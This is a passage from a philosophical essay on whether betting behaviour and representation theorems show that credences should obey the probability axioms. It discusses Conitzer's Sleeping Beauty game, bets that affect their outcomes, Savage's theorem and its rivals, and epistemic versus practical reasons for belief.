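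Conitzer then adds a biased coin. With probability 0.99 it lands heads and Beauty plays this game. If it lands tails, she gets $100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times in either case, so her credence in heads should be 0.99, and with that credence she still presses Right. Her expected payment is $99. If she mistakenly had a credence of 0.01 in heads, she would press Left, and her expected payment under the true probabilities would be $201.

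An evidential decision theorist would avoid the trap, and Conitzer allows that some readers may blame causal decision theory. He proves that the trap can't arise for causal theorists in games where each choice adds its own amount to the total and doesn't affect what the other choices are worth. In these games a causal thirder always gets the highest expected total, and a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. He does not think this necessarily settles the question in favour of ⅓. One reason for caution is that an evidential halfer pays the same prices as the causal thirder, as the table shows.

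### Bets that affect what they are about

In the examples so far, betting has not affected how the coin lands. Rabinowicz and Eriksson discuss more ordinary cases in which making a bet, or just being able to make one, changes how likely the bettor is to win. They call this interference.

Suppose Anna is 0.9 confident that she will fall asleep before midnight. If she had money on it, she would lie awake worrying, and she is only 0.5 confident that she would fall asleep in that case. So she won't pay more than 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if she falls asleep before midnight, although she is right to be 0.9 confident as long as she doesn't buy one. She can also easily stay up until midnight, so if 40p is worth the lost sleep to her, she will sell a ticket for 40p and stay awake to make sure it doesn't pay. But she would also buy one for 40p or 45p, so no single price counts as her fair price.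 The stakes matter too, since she may not stay up for 40p but probably would for £400.

An offer can also carry information. Anna's credence in rain is 0.7, but if a stranger offers to sell her a ticket on rain, she may suspect that he knows something and lower her credence to 0.6. If he offers to buy one from her, she may raise it to 0.8. She will then buy only below 60p and sell only above 80p. Flora also had a gap between her prices, but her credence in rain was imprecise, while Anna's is precise at every moment.

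Bradley and Leitgeb don't find such cases worrying, because Anna's price still matches the credence she has after hearing the offer. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the point of offering the bet was to find out what she thought before she heard it. De Finetti's solution, in which she names a price before the other person chooses a side, doesn't help. If she suspects that he knows tomorrow's weather, her credence may stay at 0.7 because she can't tell which side he will choose, but she would be foolish to trade at 70p.

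Their repair is to match the price with a different credence. On their proposal, a bet on A is acceptable to Anna if the price of a £1 ticket is no higher than

c(if she made the bet, A would be true | she has the opportunity to make it).

The formula gives 0.5 for the ticket on falling asleep and 0.6 for the stranger's ticket on rain. If making the bet doesn't affect A and the opportunity to bet is no evidence about A, the formula reduces to her ordinary credence in A.

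The formula follows causal decision theory, so it ignores anything that accepting the bet merely reveals about the bettor. Someone who is confident that she isn't a gambler may bet that she isn't, even though accepting the bet is some evidence that she is. Rabinowicz and Eriksson also admit that the formula is too simple, because a person can learn about her own inclinations while deciding. The formula corrects only the probability of winning, but the double-charging bookmaker's customers also need to correct for the stakes.

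With this formula, we can calculate Anna's price from her credences, but we can't work backwards from her price of 50p to her credence of 0.9 that she will fall asleep. We could instead imagine a duplicate of Anna who bets from another world, where her bets can't keep the real Anna awake. Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that we must already know what a credence is to decide which imaginary bets would reveal it. They would rather define beliefs by their two roles of tracking the truth and guiding action, where betting is only one example of the actions they guide.

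## Does betting as if you hold a credence show that you hold it or should?

Anna's price for a single ticket can depend on the bookmaker's terms, or on whether the bet would keep her awake. One way round this is to consider all her preferences together. A representation theorem is a result of the following kind. If a person's preferences among options obey certain axioms, there is exactly one probability distribution, and essentially one way of assigning utilities, by which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. (The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.)

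Step 3 of the pragmatic argument seems to need a theorem like this, because that step infers that P is Anna's credence function from the fact that she bets as if it were.

### What the theorems prove

The best-known representation theorem is Savage's, from 1954. Ramsey had used a coin to measure Anna's utilities, and then used the utilities to measure her credences. Savage measured credences first. If Anna would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a coin lands heads, he counted rain as more probable for her than heads. Her credence can be given a number by comparing rain with a series of tosses. Suppose she doesn't mind which of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses a prize depends on. If she would rather the prize depended on rain than on any 716 of the sequences, but would rather it depended on any 717 of them than on rain, her credence in rain is between 716/1,024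 and 717/1,024, or about 0.70. More tosses would narrow the range.

Savage's axioms ensure that her comparisons can be this fine and that they are consistent. For example, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Another axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires her to compare two options by ignoring any cases in which they have the same result. Ellsberg's respondents violated this principle. A yellow ball loses under both options in his first choice and wins under both in his second, so the change should have made no difference, but it reversed their preference between red and black.

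Ordinary preferences are often inconsistent. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, mention people who will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. A defender of the theorem can reply that the axioms describe a rational person's preferences. But this makes the theorem part of an argument about what people should be like, and *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* warns that decision theorists have often failed to separate that task from measuring a person's beliefs.

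### Rival descriptions of the same choices

Even for someone who obeys every axiom, the theorem guarantees only that one *probabilistic* set of credences fits her preferences. Lyle Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that other credences fit them too if we change the decision rule. Take each of Anna's probabilities p and replace it with

b = 1 + 9p.

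Her credences now run from 1 for a contradiction to 10 for a tautology. She believes in rain to degree 7.3 and in no rain to degree 3.7. These add up to 11, although her credence in "rain or no rain" is 10, so she breaks the addition rule. Suppose she also uses a different rule for choosing, which is to subtract 1 from each credence before multiplying it by the value of the outcome. Buying a rain ticket for 60p is then worth

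(7.3 − 1) × 40 − (3.7 − 1) × 60 = 90.

By the usual rule it is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10. The new rule gives every option nine times its usual value, so the two rules always rank Anna's options in the same order. We therefore couldn't tell from any choice she made which set of credences she has.

A natural objection is that this is only a change of units, like going from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The objection seems right for Zynda's own example, because in the new units the addition rule becomes b(A or B) = b(A) + b(B) − 1, and Anna obeys it. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines when two such descriptions are different psychological theories and when they are two ways of writing the same one.

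Other substitutions are harder to dismiss. Suppose Anna's credences are the squares of the usual ones, 0.49 in rain and 0.09 in no rain, and she takes their square roots before weighing outcomes. She again makes all the same choices. But this seems to describe a different person, who is less confident of rain and bets more boldly given her confidence. Meacham and Weisberg use a more extreme formula, 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns a credence of 0 into −1, a credence of ½ into 0, and certainty into infinity.

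All these substitutions preserve the order in which Anna ranks propositions from least to most likely. As Meacham and Weisberg present it, Zynda's response is that only this ranking is real and the numbers are a convenience. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a related approach of de Finetti's, which starts from comparisons of confidence and doesn't mention choices. De Finetti conjectured that if a person's comparisons meet five simple conditions, such as never being more confident of a contradiction than of anything else, then exactly one probability distribution fits those comparisons. The conjecture was false, and the theorem needs a sixth condition so complicated that many people struggle to accept it as a basic rule of rationality. If a person's comparisons meet all six, we can by convention use the one distribution that fits.

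This approach protects probabilism by removing most of its content. The football fan's credences of 0.4 in a home win, 0.2 in a draw and 0.5 in one or the other rank the three propositions in the same order as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 would. If only the order is real, he hasn't made a mistake. Meacham and Weisberg also argue that the sizes of the gaps between credences matter in psychology. Nobody needs to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one takes a little longer, presumably because the two credences are close.

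### Money that is worth more in the rain

A second kind of rival description keeps the probability axioms and the usual decision rule but changes the utilities. So far Anna has valued a pound equally whatever the weather. But if she has to take a taxi when it rains, she might value an extra pound more on a wet day. Her choices depend only on the product of each state's probability and the value of the outcome in that state. The table shows three people for whom these products are the same.

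| Credence in rain | Value of £1 if it rains | Value of £1 if it stays dry | Product for rain | Product for no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.375 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If all bets are settled after the weather is known, each of these people values a bet that gains x pounds in rain and y pounds in dry weather at 0.7x + 0.3y pounds. So all three have a fair price of 70p for a ticket on rain, and they agree about every other bet on the weather, even though one of them thinks rain is unlikely.

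Economists call utilities like those in the second and third rows state-dependent. Savage's theorem singles out 0.7 because it represents a person as assigning each outcome the same value in every state, though her choices don't show that she does. Suppose Anna lives in France, spends only euros, and is ½ confident that the British government will win an election. If it wins, a pound will be worth €1.25, and if it loses, €1. Her fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if the government wins is 50 cents. Her fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it wins, with both price and prize paid after the election, is about 56p, because she wins her pounds when they are worth more. An observer who assumed that the pound had a constant value to her would conclude that her credence was 0.56.

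Describing the outcomes more fully, so that "a pound when it is raining" and "a pound when it is dry" count as different things, creates another problem. Savage's method requires preferences about receiving any outcome in any state, and it is hard to know what Anna should think of receiving a pound-when-it-is-raining on a dry day. Meacham and Weisberg add that if the theorem is meant to tell us what we ought to be like, it implies that we ought not to have state-dependent utilities. That is implausible, since it is not irrational to want taxi money more when it rains.

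### Acting as if

Even if we could rule out all these rivals, so that only one set of credences and utilities fitted Anna's choices, we would still have only a description of how she behaves. Hájek mocks the step from that description to her state of mind. He imagines a theorem that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms acts as if warring voodoo spirits inside her settled what she does, and nobody would conclude from such a theorem that the spirits exist.

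Meacham and Weisberg give the more everyday example of a cash machine, which can be described as a human teller who never tires but isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose choices maximise expected utility, receives a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he would like that to happen, but he still chooses plans that keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him the credences he had before the blow, which he no longer holds.

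To exclude such cases, the argument needs a premise that Christensen calls Representation Accuracy: if a unique set of credences and utilities fits a person's preferences, she actually has them. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems give no indication that this premise is true. He prefers to start with the accuracy argument for probabilistic credences and derive rules for preferences from them.

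Meacham and Weisberg argue that Representation Accuracy is either unsupported or empty. If it is a claim about human psychology, it concerns people whose preferences obey all the axioms, and psychologists have never observed any. Such people might maximise expected utility, or they might have reached the same preferences some other way. If it is a definition of "credence", anyone who has credences automatically obeys probabilism, and anyone whose preferences break the axioms has no credences to criticise. The theorem therefore gives an incoherent person no reason to change her mind on either reading.

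Christensen tries to replace the premise with the norm that a rational person prefers a prize on B to the same prize on A exactly when she is more confident of B than of A. This norm is appealing even to someone who has never heard of expected utility. However, as Meacham and Weisberg point out, it constrains only the order of a person's credences. If Anna's credences were the squares of probabilities, she could satisfy the norm and still break the addition rule.

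A more cautious defender could conclude only that people should choose as if they had probabilistic credences. Meacham and Weisberg think this concedes defeat, because the argument began by assuming that preferences should obey the axioms, and choosing as if one maximised expected utility is just another way of obeying them.

That criticism is fair against arguments from Savage's axioms, but it doesn't apply to the theorems about winnings. Kelly began with the growth of wealth and Wald with payoffs, and reaching the as-if claim from there required proofs. In these cases a bettor learns something from the claim she didn't assume, even if she doesn't learn what to believe.

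### Is a credence more than its effect on choice?

Patrick Maher would deny that there is a gap between choosing as if one had a credence and having it. He holds a form of interpretivism, on which a person has whatever credences and utilities belong to the best overall interpretation of her. Christensen quotes his description of credences and utilities as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". For Maher, an attribution is correct if it makes good sense of her preferences and better sense than any competitor does. So if probabilistic credences fit her preferences perfectly, she needs nothing more to have them.

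Interpretivists can reject voodoo spirits as an explanation of someone's choices. If the spirits always push her exactly where her expected utilities would, they make her no easier to understand, so they are a worse interpretation. Interpretivists can also consider more of the preferences of the clerk who deals in rain tickets at 70p on her employer's orders. She takes an umbrella when she leaves the shop and wouldn't bet her own money against rain at those odds, so a credence of 0.7 no longer fits. This reply saves interpretivism, but only by conceding that someone's betting prices may not reveal her credences.

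Holmes is more difficult, because all his preferences point the same way. An interpretivist will deny that the story makes sense, because if Holmes would protect Adler in every situation, there is no reason to say that he wants her in danger. Christensen would answer that we use credences to explain more than choices. An athlete performs badly because she is not confident of success. A man grows more frightened as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in the house. Patients improve because they are confident that they have taken an effective medicine, and this placebo effect doesn't depend on any choice they make. If Holmes gloated whenever he thought Adler was in danger, we might well trust his mood over his behaviour. The interpretation that best fits a person as a whole need not be the one that fits her choices perfectly.

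Functionalists say that a credence is whatever inner state plays a certain role in a person's life. Ramsey's causal account of belief is an early version with a narrow role. Functionalism handles Hájek's spirits and the cash machine better than interpretivism does, because it makes credences depend on what is going on inside. But whether it closes the gap between betting and credence depends on how we specify the role. If the role is only to produce choices, Christensen objects, the view doesn't explain why the man's disposition to bet that there is an intruder should go along with fear. The natural explanation is that his confidence causes both. If we widen the role to include fear, inference and surprise, as most functionalists would, a credence can play most of its role in someone whose bets don't match it.

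Lina Eriksson and Hájek describe an extreme case, a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He gazes at the mountains and is more confident of some things about them than of others, but he wouldn't act to bring anything about. Christensen reaches a similar case gradually. We can imagine caring less and less about more and more things, and it doesn't seem that we would lose our beliefs as a result.

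A functionalist may reply that the monk would bet on his opinions if he came to want something. Christensen answers that the monk's nature might make wanting impossible, or that whatever gave him desires might also destroy his picture of the world. A better functionalist reply is that the monk is in the kind of state that guides choices in other people, much as a heart that has stopped is still an organ for pumping blood. This reply keeps the general link between credence and action. But it allows that a particular person's credences may not guide that person's choices, and the pragmatic argument is addressed to particular people.

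### When a credence pays

Step 4 of the argument, that rationality requires Anna to have the credences, has a different problem. Suppose Ben joins a syndicate that prices football tickets by a formula. He knows nothing about football, but the formula has made money for ten years, so when it prices a ticket on a home win at 40p, he buys below 40p and sells above it. This is a sensible policy, and he can follow it without forming any opinion about the match.

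If the formula's prices have agreed with the results for ten years, that seems a good reason for him to form a credence of about 0.4 in a home win. But the evidence is how often the home side won, and the profits matter only as a sign of that. We can check this by separating profit from frequency. For customers of the bookmaker who charges double on tails, the most profitable formula would price heads at a third of a pound, but nobody who knew his terms would take its record of profit as a reason to be only one-third confident of heads.

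Philosophers describe this as a difference between epistemic and practical reasons. An epistemic reason for a belief bears on whether it is true, while a practical reason bears on whether it would be good to have it. Black clouds give Anna an epistemic reason to be confident of rain, whereas a prize for being confident of rain would give her a practical one.

Evidentialists hold that only evidence can make a belief rational, and they can point to how people form opinions. If someone offered Anna £1,000 to be 0.9 confident of rain, she couldn't become that confident just by deciding to, the way she can decide to post a price of 90p. She might need hypnosis, but looking at the sky changes her credence at once.

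An evidentialist will therefore not be persuaded by the profits of coherence. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz compares the Dutchman who exploits incoherent people with an equally imaginary Frenchman who rewards them richly. The Frenchman would make incoherence useful but no less epistemically irrational, so it is unclear why the Dutchman's threat should count as an epistemic reason for coherence. Christensen makes a related point about preferences. If psychologists discovered that only people with paranoid delusions have preferences orderly enough to satisfy the axioms, that would be a benefit of the delusions, but it would not make them any less delusional.

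Pragmatists reply that these examples all involve the wrong sort of benefit. The Frenchman pays people for being in a certain state, whatever the weather. Anna, by contrast, makes money because her credence in rain guides her choices, and pragmatists think guiding choices is part of what credences are for. On this view, judging her credence by how well it guides her is like judging a map by whether it gets her home, which is the right sort of reason to prefer an accurate map.

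This is a good answer to the Frenchman, and the link between Brier penalties and betting losses supports it. But the credence that guides action best isn't always the most accurate. In Conitzer's game, Sleeping Beauty does better on average with a badly mistaken credence in heads than with the right one. Similarly, an athlete might have a 0.3 chance of winning if she is realistic and a 0.5 chance if she is 0.9 confident. The extra confidence helps her, but it is still too high, since she wins only half the time.

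The pragmatist can set such cases aside by counting only the benefits that a credence brings because it is accurate, as Tang thinks Ramsey did. The Sleeping Beauty in Conitzer's game then has no reason to be wrong about the coin. But with this restriction the pragmatist nearly agrees with the evidentialist. Anna's credence is good because it fits the world, and her winnings are a sign that it does.

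### Having a reason for a credence

A person may also have a good epistemic reason for a credence without being irrational for lacking it. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, bases a weaker alternative to probabilism on this distinction. Someone who reads a careful study finding that coffee is healthy has support for being confident that it is. If she ignores the study and becomes confident out of wishful thinking, she still has that support, but she doesn't hold the belief rationally. Epistemologists call the support propositional justification, and call a belief doxastically justified when a person holds it on a proper basis. Dogramaci objects that probabilists conflate the two.

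His main example is the trillionth digit of π. Whether that digit is a 2 is a matter of mathematics, so probabilism requires a credence of 0 or 1. Yet 1/10 seems rational for someone who hasn't looked it up. The long-run argument seems to support him here. Suppose Anna prices tickets on 1,000 remote digits of π, each paying £1 if the digit is a 2, and trades with people who know no more about the digits than she does. If about a tenth of the digits are 2s, she will roughly break even at 10p a ticket. If she tried to satisfy the axiom by setting every price at zero, she would give the tickets away and pay out about £100 on them. She would win more with the right mixture of zeros and ones, but she can't find it without doing the calculations.

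Dogramaci compares credences with ordinary beliefs in mathematics. Lagrange proved that every natural number is the sum of four squares. This follows from simple axioms of arithmetic, but a person who accepts the axioms isn't irrational for not believing the theorem. She may believe it once she, or someone she trusts, has derived it in small steps. Dogramaci thinks that rational credences come from similar steps, and that the rules for forming them permit people to draw conclusions but don't require them to draw every one. For example, if half the cars on a road are red and a sixth of the red ones are BMWs, someone may conclude that the chance of the next car being a red BMW is 1/12, but she doesn't have to form such credences about every car.

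The permission becomes a requirement when she is interested in the question, or ought to be. In an experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a description of a woman called Linda, and many thought it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Dogramaci is inclined to excuse someone who forms these two opinions separately. But once that person has compared them and seen that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, keeping both would be irrational.

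He is therefore open to the view that every rational person has propositional justification for credences that obey the probability axioms. These are the credences she would reach if she followed the right rules without tiring or making a mistake. The football fan has this kind of justification for raising his credence in "home win or draw" from 0.5 to 0.6, if 0.4 and 0.2 are the right credences for the separate results. The fan needn't be at fault until the question matters to him, which might happen when a bookmaker offers him all three tickets.

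Dogramaci says early in the paper that the well-known arguments for probabilism may support this weaker thesis. By the end he has accepted other philosophers' objections to the Dutch book and representation theorem arguments, and relies more on the accuracy argument. He grants that coherent credences are more accurate, but denies that rationality therefore requires them. A person who believed every mathematical truth would also be more accurate than the rest of us, but that doesn't make us irrational.
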